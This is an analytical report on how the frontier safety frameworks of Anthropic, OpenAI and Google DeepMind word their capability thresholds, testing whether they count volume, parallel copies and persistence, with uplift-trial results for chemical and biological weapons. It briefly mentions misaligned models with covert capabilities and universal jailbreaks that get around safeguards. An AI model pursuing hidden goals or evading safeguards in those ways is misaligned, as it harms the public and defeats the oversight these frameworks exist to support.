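# How the capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat individual expertise and quantity of work

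## What a capability threshold is and how to test one for quantity

The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities that would make their models dangerous and links each one to safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The description of a dangerous capability is called a capability threshold. Once a model fits the description, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

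Many of the thresholds describe skill, either by comparing the model with an expert or by describing a beginner who could complete a single dangerous project with the model's help. But a developer or a customer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, for weeks, and have them attempt the same task repeatedly. A model that is mediocre at a task can then do harm through the number of its attempts. Whether the thresholds cover that kind of harm depends on their exact wording, so it helps to know which texts are in force, what depends on them and how to analyze a sentence from one.

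### The three frameworks and their versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is the oldest of the three. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. This version has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It has no threshold for cyberattacks.

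OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for risks that Google rates as significant but less than severe.

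The version numbers matter because the companies keep changing the wording. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, and according to its changelog, only version 3.2 left the thresholds unchanged. Some of the changes fixed ambiguities. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) explained that an earlier phrase about doubling the rate of progress could have meant doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified capabilities, and version 3.4 revised the same threshold again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story from November 2026, reports that Anthropic is considering another update.

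OpenAI's position is less settled. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement about a new model, still applied the existing framework, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, described safeguards at each stage from research to release. The April 2025 text is therefore the one to read for now.

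The three frameworks are separate from the documents that the companies write for regulators. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and handles legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in other documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European law. OpenAI says there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

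### What reaching a threshold triggers

OpenAI attaches the firmest consequences to its thresholds. It may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must apply security controls during development. (The High threshold for AI self-improvement requires only the security controls.) At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. For every Critical threshold, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

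A determination is a decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, it starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group considers the results and any other evidence, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

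OpenAI made its first Critical determination on 1 September 2026, for Astra, but it had begun taking precautions before then. In August the company said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then it had paused activities involving Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This fits the framework, under which OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

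Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP contained a comparable commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For each threshold, the policy now lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of its competitors, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

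Much of what a threshold requires of Anthropic is therefore public explanation. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report saying whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets the corresponding standard. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The threshold for automated AI research has extra consequences. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and if the report on such a model is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer must see the unredacted text. Anthropic also promises to delay development or deployment of highly capable models if necessary, but only when it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor or strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong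 safety measures of their own.

In a filing with the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a system card dated the day before, the company's newest model had not met it by itself. Both statements can be true, because this threshold can describe the pace of a whole company's research as well as the ability of one model. This matters for quantity because it shows that a threshold does not have to be about a single model doing a single task.

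Google sets an alert threshold for each CCL to warn that a model might reach it before the next full assessment. Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google accepts the remaining risk if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the weights are secure enough. For a CCL, a safety case (a structured argument that deployment is safe) has to inform the judgment about safeguards. Google requires that judgment only for external release, except for the CCLs on machine-learning research, where it also requires it for high-risk internal use.

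All three companies allow themselves some flexibility in case other developers are less careful. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than that developer. Google takes into account what other public models can already do. Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, but when that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in overseeing the company.

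How a company treats a model that falls short of every threshold matters just as much for quantity. Under the FSF, Google deems such a model an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That inference is sound where ability limits the harm, but weaker where the number of tries does, since a model below every described level of skill can still succeed now and then. Google monitors its models after release, which might reveal such harm later. OpenAI has a similar default, as its Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action when the automated tests stay under their preset levels. Anthropic is somewhat less exposed to this problem, at least on paper, because each risk report has to assess the overall level of risk whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

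### The parts of a threshold sentence

Threshold sentences are dense, and the three companies build them differently. It is easier to compare them after splitting each one into six parts: who acts, whom the model is compared with, the baseline, the unit of work, the outcome, and any number, cost or duration. Take an invented example about insurance fraud, which no company has in its framework:

> The model enables someone with no insurance experience to produce, within one day, a false injury claim as convincing as one an experienced claims adjuster could write, and so to cause an insurer a serious loss. The person could not have done this with the tools of 2021.

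| Part | In the invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Who acts | A person with no experience of insurance, using the model |
| Whom the model is compared with | An experienced claims adjuster |
| Baseline | What the same person could do with the tools of 2021 |
| Unit of work | One false injury claim |
| Outcome | A serious loss to an insurer |
| Number, cost or duration | One day per claim |

The comparison and the baseline are easy to confuse. The comparison with a claims adjuster determines how good the result has to be. Expert equivalence means defining a threshold by whether the model can do or replace what a skilled person does. The baseline, the tools of 2021, determines how much of the result a reader may credit to the model. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model over such a baseline. A sentence can contain one without the other. For example, "the model writes claims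 as well as an adjuster" expresses expert equivalence but has no baseline. In "the model makes a beginner much better at writing claims than a search engine would", the search engine is the baseline, and there is no comparison with an expert.

The actor in a threshold may be a beginner, a specialist, a well-funded team, or the model alone. Changing the actor can change what the threshold covers more than any other edit. If a person has to work with the model on each claim, that person's working hours limit the number of claims, whereas a model acting alone is limited only by money and computers.

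The relevant part for quantity is the unit of work, which here is "a claim", in the singular. A plural would not make the quantity much clearer, because "claims" could mean two or two million.

The companies also set a high bar for the outcome. OpenAI counts a harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. One false insurance claim falls far short of both standards. At $20,000 each, it would take ten million successful claims to reach $200 billion. OpenAI also sets thresholds only in areas where the harm is felt immediately once it happens, or where no feasible remedy exists. Losses that build up over months, while insurers have time to respond, fit that condition poorly.

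A number, cost or duration does not always measure quantity. In the invented sentence, "within one day" limits how long a single claim may take, but not how many claims the model produces or how long it could keep going.

### Volume, parallelism and persistence

Quantity has three components. Volume is the total number of attempts or completed tasks, such as ten thousand false claims in a year. Parallelism means many copies of a model working at the same time. Persistence means a model keeps working for a long period without a person restarting or directing it. For example, a copy might spend months filing a claim, reading the rejection, changing its approach and filing again.

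A simple formula connects them. If *c* copies each make *r* attempts a day for *T* days, the number of attempts is

N = c × r × T.

Ten copies that each make ten attempts a day reach 300 attempts in three days, while one copy working at the same rate needs thirty days. The insurer has far less time to notice the shorter campaign, but the single copy has a month of rejections to learn from. The formula leaves out that learning, so it understates the effect of persistence whenever later attempts improve on earlier ones. It is also of little use for work that consists of one very long attempt, which can't succeed at all without persistence.

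Now let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *H* the harm from one success. Expected harm, meaning the average over many repetitions of the whole campaign, is

N × p × H.

Sometimes a single success is all that matters, as with a weapon or an intrusion into a critical system. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the failure of one has no bearing on the next, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

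1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts, which is 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is one in a thousand.

The worry about expert equivalence is that a model much less skilled than an expert can still be more likely to succeed if it makes enough attempts. Suppose a human expert succeeds half the time and can make only one attempt, while a model succeeds 1% of the time. The model is fifty times worse per attempt, so an evaluator would correctly conclude that it falls below a threshold requiring expert performance. Yet over 300 independent attempts, the model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with the expert's 50%.

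For harms that add up, the expected value is the more useful figure, and it can show that even a very large amount of work falls short of a threshold. If a hundred copies each filed a thousand fraudulent claims a day for a year, and insurers paid 1% of them at $20,000 each, the 36.5 million attempts would lead to 365,000 payments and a loss of $7.3 billion. That is enormous for the insurance business but still far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. The actual loss would surely be smaller, because insurers would not keep paying 1% of claims as fraud increased.

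One limit of the argument from quantity is that more attempts don't help if p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is zero. A model that cannot do a necessary step will fail however many times it tries. In practice it is hard to know that p is zero, because a company can run a test a hundred times without a success even when the model is capable of one. A model with a 3% success rate would produce that result about one time in twenty, and a model with a 0.1% success rate would produce it nine times in ten. Yet the model with the 0.1% rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 independent attempts. OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty when it treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model could do.

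The other limit is that attempts may not be independent, and quantity helps less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose that 80% of targets are impossible for the model, and that each attempt on the remaining 20% succeeds 5% of the time. Averaged over all targets, p is still 1%, so a test that draws targets at random would give the same score as before. But an attacker who picks one target at random and directs every attempt at it can never have more than a 20% chance of success, because the target is impossible 80% of the time.

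| Number of attempts | Every attempt independent, p = 1% | All attempts on one random target, average p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 95% | 20% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 20% |

This ceiling does not apply to an attacker who does not care which victim falls. If each of the 300 attempts goes to a new random target, the attempts are independent again and the chance of at least one success returns to 95%. Quantity therefore helps an attacker most when any victim will do, rather than a particular one. Attacking a single target can also limit the expected harm, because a second break-in at the same firm may add little to the damage from the first. N × p × H therefore overstates the damage unless each success causes new harm.

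Three hundred copies of one AI model are likely to share more failures than three hundred human specialists, who have had different teachers and made different mistakes. The copies have the same weights, so a gap in what the model knows is a gap in all of them. Detection has a comparable effect, because one failure can prevent later attempts. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that the defender notices and shuts the campaign down, a model with p at 1% succeeds in only about 17% of campaigns, however many attempts it had planned.

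Skill and quantity can also be hard to separate. One common way to get better results from a model is best-of-N, which means generating many answers and keeping the best. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its dangerous-capability tests had left this technique out. Google tries to give models appropriate computing power when it tests them. If a model drafts a hundred insurance claims internally and files one, it does the computing for a hundred drafts, but the insurer receives only one claim. It makes sense to define an attempt by the threshold's own unit of work, so that the hundred drafts count as part of the model's skill and raise p.

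### The quantity test

To test a threshold for quantity, we hold skill per task fixed, so that *p* and *H* don't change, and increase the number of copies, the number of attempts or the length of operation. We then check whether the threshold's wording would give a different verdict.

Quantity does not affect whether a model meets the threshold in the invented sentence. A model that lets a beginner produce one convincing claim in a day meets it, and so does a model that produces a hundred thousand. A model whose claims fall a little short of the adjuster's standard does not meet the threshold, even if someone runs the model a hundred thousand times and a thousand claims get through.

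Three verdicts are possible:

- **Quantity is in the wording.** An example would be "the model can produce ten thousand convincing false claims a month for less than $5 each". Ten copies might meet this where one copy would not.
- **Quantity is only in the stated rationale.** The threshold describes a single claim, but the company explains beside it that insurers could not cope with a flood of them. The authors had quantity in mind, and a reader who applies the threshold literally would still never need to count anything.
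- **Quantity is absent.** Neither the threshold nor the explanation that goes with it depends on how many attempts, copies or days are involved.

The verdict on a rationale matters because deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves judgment. OpenAI bases its determinations on the totality of the evidence, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The people making these decisions may well interpret a threshold in light of the reasons given for it. But the text doesn't require them to, so an outsider couldn't cite it to fault them for ignoring those reasons.

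A cost limit counts as quantity only if more copies or more attempts could change whether the model meets it. A low price per task matters partly because it makes high volume affordable, but "for less than $5 a claim" can be as true of one claim as of a million. An outcome can involve quantity even if the sentence contains no count of claims. If the invented sentence ended with "and so raises total losses from fraud by a tenth", every additional successful claim would bring the total closer to the threshold. Quantity would then be part of the wording, provided that the total covers all uses of the model and not just the loss from one incident.

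The phrase "the model" may be the hardest to interpret. It can mean the trained weights, and so every copy running anywhere, or one copy working on one task. "The model can cause a billion dollars of fraud" covers the combined output of a thousand copies only on the first, wider reading. The frameworks do not always make clear which reading applies. Google refers to "models or systems" when it defines its CCLs, and OpenAI applies its framework to agentic systems as well as models, which leaves room for the wider reading. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one of its four entries depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system, a fact about deployment that no test of a single copy could reveal. Where both readings are possible, readers usually have to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. A threshold about one beginner working on one project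 suggests one copy, while a threshold that compares the model with an entire workforce suggests many.

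## Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons thresholds, written around a novice or a specialist

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At both companies, the lower threshold covers people with modest training who use a model to make a known kind of weapon, and the upper one mostly covers skilled people who use it to make a new kind. None of the four thresholds specifies a number of attempts, copies or days of operation. But both companies have given reasons for their thresholds that depend on how many people become able to make such weapons.

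### The wording in force

The lower threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that help "novice" actors enough for them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is about the same level of expertise as in Anthropic's threshold.

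Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a model that could help a well-resourced team design and deploy a new weapon for which the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of the world's leading specialists. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

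| Part | Anthropic, lower | Anthropic, upper | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | A well-resourced team | "Novice" actors | An expert, or the model with equipment |
| Whom the model is compared with | Nobody | One world-leading specialist | Nobody | Nobody |
| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 | The tools of 2021 | None stated |
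| Unit of work | Making or obtaining weapons and deploying them | One project, from design to deployment | Creating known threats | One novel threat, or one production cycle |
| Outcome | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | None beyond creating the threat | For the expert's route, a "highly dangerous" threat |
| Number, cost or duration | None | A budget of millions of dollars; hundreds of specialists | None | None |

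The baselines stay fixed while models improve, so small gains add up, and a model that is hardly better than its predecessor can still be far more capable than the tools of 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold once had a baseline too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared what attackers with funding, up to a year of time and no specialized expertise could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The one-year limit does not measure quantity of work, and neither does the one-day limit in the insurance example.

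Another change to the lower threshold matters more for quantity. The wording in version 2.2 set no minimum size for the weapons, although Anthropic kept a confidential list of the capabilities that worried it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped many people make small weapons would have fit the older wording. Under the newer wording, each weapon seems to need catastrophic potential, because the phrase describes the weapons and not their combined effect. One could still argue that many small attacks add up to a catastrophe.

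Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds. OpenAI had already made a similar cut. Its December 2023 beta framework tracked these weapons together with chemical and biological threats, but version 2 leaves them as a subject for further research.

### One specialist's knowledge

Anthropic's lower threshold covers groups as well as individuals, and its upper one describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programs. But that team exists before it gets the model, and the model fills the role of the one member the team could not easily hire.

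A footnote puts the number of suitable specialists in the hundreds, but the model only has to replace one. Their rarity still affects how many teams could carry out an attack. Suppose that 300 people have the necessary knowledge and that one in a thousand of them would work for a team planning mass murder. Most likely, no such team could find a specialist. If a model can replace the specialist, every team with the money and the model can go ahead. Whether there are two such teams or forty makes no difference to whether the model meets Anthropic's threshold.

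In version 2.2, Anthropic provisionally defined the upper threshold as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. It now compares the model's contribution with that of one member of such a team rather than the whole team.

OpenAI's expert route to Critical also starts from one person, but one who is already skilled. The model enables this person to go from a known threat to a novel one. OpenAI does not specify whose knowledge that step would otherwise require, so this route has no expert equivalence in the strict sense. An expert who develops a novel threat because the model works fast or makes many suggestions would count just as much as one who does so because of a single brilliant suggestion.

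### The revision of May 2026

Anthropic's upper threshold has had three main wordings since 2025. Version 2.2 described a substantial boost to moderately resourced state programs, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 covered systems that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, a model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons to meet the threshold.

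In its changelog, Anthropic said only that the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about. The revision made the threshold stricter about what the model must contribute but more lenient about how much damage the weapons must be capable of causing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough.

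That stricter requirement makes it harder for quantity of work to count. A hundred copies of a model searching papers, checking calculations and drafting plans might well help a weapons team significantly, and would help more than one copy. But under the current wording, this help does not count unless some of the work replaces the specialist. Version 2.2 came closest to including quantity, because extra copies can accelerate a process even if each is no more skilled.

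In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a published document on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most forms of world-class expertise. It also judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

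That sounds a lot like significant help. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the previous threshold, because of the higher bar for damage. But a model can now make a capable team faster and more likely to succeed without crossing the current threshold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic is looking only at that path. He also expects Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when the model is obviously risky in the way the threshold was trying to capture. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 supports this expectation. Without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic added filters that restrict advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the model's public version, and planned to give only vetted users access to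 those abilities. Good judgment can make up for narrow wording, but Mowshowitz points out that the original purpose of such thresholds was to agree on the response in advance.

### Numbers in the reasons

OpenAI lists the risk it wants to prevent next to each threshold. For High, that risk is a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of chemical or biological terror attacks by non-state groups. The frequency of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, but the threshold covers only whether the model enables a novice to create the weapon. If one novice a year tries, with a 10% chance of success, the expected rate is one attack every ten years. If twenty try, each with the same chance, it is two a year. The number of people who try doesn't affect whether the model meets the threshold.

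At Critical, OpenAI describes the risk as "proliferating" the ability to create a novel threat that could kill millions, which again suggests that many people would gain that ability. But the threshold requires only "an expert". OpenAI's general definition of Critical also leaves little room for quantity to matter, because the capabilities must present a "qualitatively new" kind of threat with no ready precedent. A tenfold increase in attacks of a familiar kind would not meet that definition, however terrible it was.

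Scale also affects which kinds of capability OpenAI tracks. One of its five criteria is that existing tools cannot already produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An increase in scale can therefore help justify having a category for biological and chemical risks, but it does not help determine whether a particular model has reached High.

Anthropic used to give its reason just as openly. In version 2.2, it explained beside the lower threshold that the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". In version 3.4, a standard for safeguards appears there instead, under which developers should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The standard describes what safeguards should achieve once a model has reached the threshold, although the likelihood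 it refers to does depend on how many people try.

Anthropic's clearest statement about numbers of users is in the changelog entry for version 2.2, which it still reproduces in the current policy. Anthropic explained there why its security standard did not have to protect against certain employees who might steal a model. It argued that the threat involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, than from theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the model would not change the risk much.

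Anthropic thus used the number of users to decide how strict a safeguard should be, although the threshold that called for the safeguard does not mention any number. This reasoning is sensible if the danger comes from many people making separate attempts, but less reassuring if one capable person is enough, because that person could be a thief or a thief's customer.

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns what a model can do for a user, so the number of unfiltered chats does not affect whether the model meets it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The number of chats overstates the danger, because contractors are a narrower group than the public.

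Anthropic staff who study actual misuse do take scale into account. The company's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) treats uplift as the extra harm an actor does with AI, and assesses it by "speed, scale, and depth". The weapons thresholds are mainly about depth, meaning what a person can do with the model that they couldn't do before.

### What the trials measured

Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from uplift trials, expert red teaming and automated tests. In uplift trials, people attempt a task with the model, sometimes alongside a control group without it. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. Many of the participants in 2026 used versions without the usual safeguards, because Anthropic would have learned little about the model's underlying ability from a refusal.

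Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes a virology trial. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, the control group averaged 0.27 of the maximum score. The best group, which used Mythos Preview as an agent able to carry out several steps by itself, averaged 0.68. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model clearly helped, but the average participant still made several errors that could ruin the result.

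For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a chemical trial with ten PhD chemists working independently. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded the results, and Anthropic reported a significant advantage for those with the model. With only three people in the control group, the size of that advantage must be quite uncertain. The biological trial had five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. Anthropic described no control group for it. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan.

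A result of zero in five is consistent with a wide range of success rates. If each team had a 5% chance of producing a plan without such gaps, all five would fail 77% of the time, but a hundred independent teams would almost certainly produce at least one such plan. A written plan is still far from a weapon, and the teams were probably not independent in the relevant sense, since all five chose the same broad type of agent.

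In the exercise closest to the upper threshold, Anthropic paired PhD biologists with experts in language models and gave them 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialized in plant diseases and the others were general microbiologists. If the generalists did as well as the specialists, that would suggest the model had made up for the missing expertise.

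With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be near the upper threshold. In September, Anthropic reported a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, the difference between the two exercises could easily be due to chance.

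Graders of the June exercise also estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams had 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, so by this estimate they worked about 36 times as fast. The estimate is rough because no team did the work without the model, but it would have been a natural starting point for asking how many plans one team could now develop in a year. Anthropic instead concluded in the system card that access to the model seemed to have removed the specialists' advantage, which is what matters for its threshold.

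Red teamers rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields, 3 means that it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means that its insights are comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median score among the biology experts was 2. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given a model a 4. Like the upper threshold, the scale measures how good the help is, and its highest level is defined by a rare specialist. It does not measure how many people could use the help or how often.

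The automated tests also compare models with people. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and experts averaged about 0.22. In a test of designing and predicting RNA sequences, Anthropic compared models with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. On a test of this kind, Mythos Preview averaged above the 75th percentile of that job market but did not consistently reach the 90th, according to *Section 2*. As far as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* could establish, Anthropic introduced no new automated test for the upper threshold between the end of May 2026 and the release of Mythos 5.1.

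Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the upper threshold, citing the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch. For the lower threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed it, and treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had. This practice goes back to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic explained on its red-team site that it could no longer rule out that its best models would help people with basic science backgrounds, so it added protections as a precaution.

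Most of the people in these trials had far more training than the lower threshold requires. The September card also includes a test with Anthropic's own STEM fellows, whose plans the company rated as only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to ask the right questions. All of these exercises measure how much a particular person or team gains, so they could not show how many people in the wider population would gain a dangerous ability. Estimating that number would require a sample of people with the backgrounds in question, a success rate for that sample, and an estimate of how many such people would try.

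### Applying the quantity test

Whether a model of a given skill meets Anthropic's lower threshold or OpenAI's High threshold doesn't change if a thousand times as many people use it or a thousand times as many copies run. Quantity appears only in the rationale for these two thresholds, and in Anthropic's case mostly in older text. It is absent from Anthropic's upper threshold, unless a team can combine many weak attempts into a substitute for the specialist. The extra attempts then count as part of the model's skill.

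OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met by two routes. In the route through an expert, quantity appears only in the stated risk. The route without human intervention implies that the model can keep working for some time, since a model that has to stop after an hour could hardly complete a production cycle. OpenAI does not state how long, and one completed cycle is enough to meet the threshold. This is also the only route on which human working hours would not limit the number of weapons, although equipment and materials still would.

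Anthropic describes weapons development as a long process with many bottlenecks, in which failure is common, and this is a good reason to write the thresholds this way. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps and an untrained person has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance on every step to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8^10, or about 11%. This increases the expected number of successes as much as having 110 times as many attackers would. If any step is impossible without expertise, adding more untrained attackers doesn't help at all.

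One success could also be enough for a catastrophe. If a model can enable one novice to make a weapon that kills thousands, the company should not wait to learn how many others could do the same. Also requiring a minimum number of capable users would only delay the safeguards. Quantity would make these thresholds more protective only as an alternative way of meeting them, for example if a model gives each of many people a small chance of making such a weapon.

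How much that alternative would add depends on how many people would seriously try. Suppose a model raises an untrained person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A trial with a few dozen participants would most likely show no successes, and the company could reasonably conclude that the model does not enable novices to make the weapon. With the model's help, the chance of at least one success would be about 1% in ten independent attempts and about 63% in a thousand. But a thousand serious weapons projects are much harder to imagine than a thousand phishing emails, because each project would need its own laboratory, materials and months of secret work.

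The models' weaknesses also limit the benefit of more attempts. Both expert and generalist participants found that Mythos 5.1 kept producing the same design however they prompted it, so running more copies would mostly produce more versions of one idea. Red teamers found that Mythos 5 gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions. A user could discover that a number was a guess by asking again, but would still need another way to find the right one.

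All of this depends on lack of expertise being the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A single case can't show how often untrained people would succeed, and experience with explosives may not carry over to biology. But if written guidance can replace more laboratory experience than the companies assume, fewer people will fail for lack of training, and the risk will depend more on how many are willing to try.

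## Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, written around added expected harm

Google defines its misuse thresholds by how much harm a model would add, which depends partly on how many people try to cause harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has three misuse CCLs, for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and one TCL for weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. None of the four mentions an expert or a novice. They could reflect the number of attempts, but whether they do in practice depends on assumptions that Google has not published.

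### The current wording

| Part | Weapons CCL | Weapons TCL | Cyber CCL | Manipulation CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Low to medium resourced actors | Low to medium resourced actors | Not stated | The model, in its interactions with people |
| What the model contributes | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | "Sufficient uplift" with high impact attacks | Systematic and substantial changes in beliefs and behavior |
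| Outcome | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Number, cost or duration | None | None | None | Only "over the course of interactions" |

Google's weapons thresholds classify attackers by resources rather than training. They cover a microbiologist or a complete beginner with a modest budget, but not a large state program. They also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds leave out.

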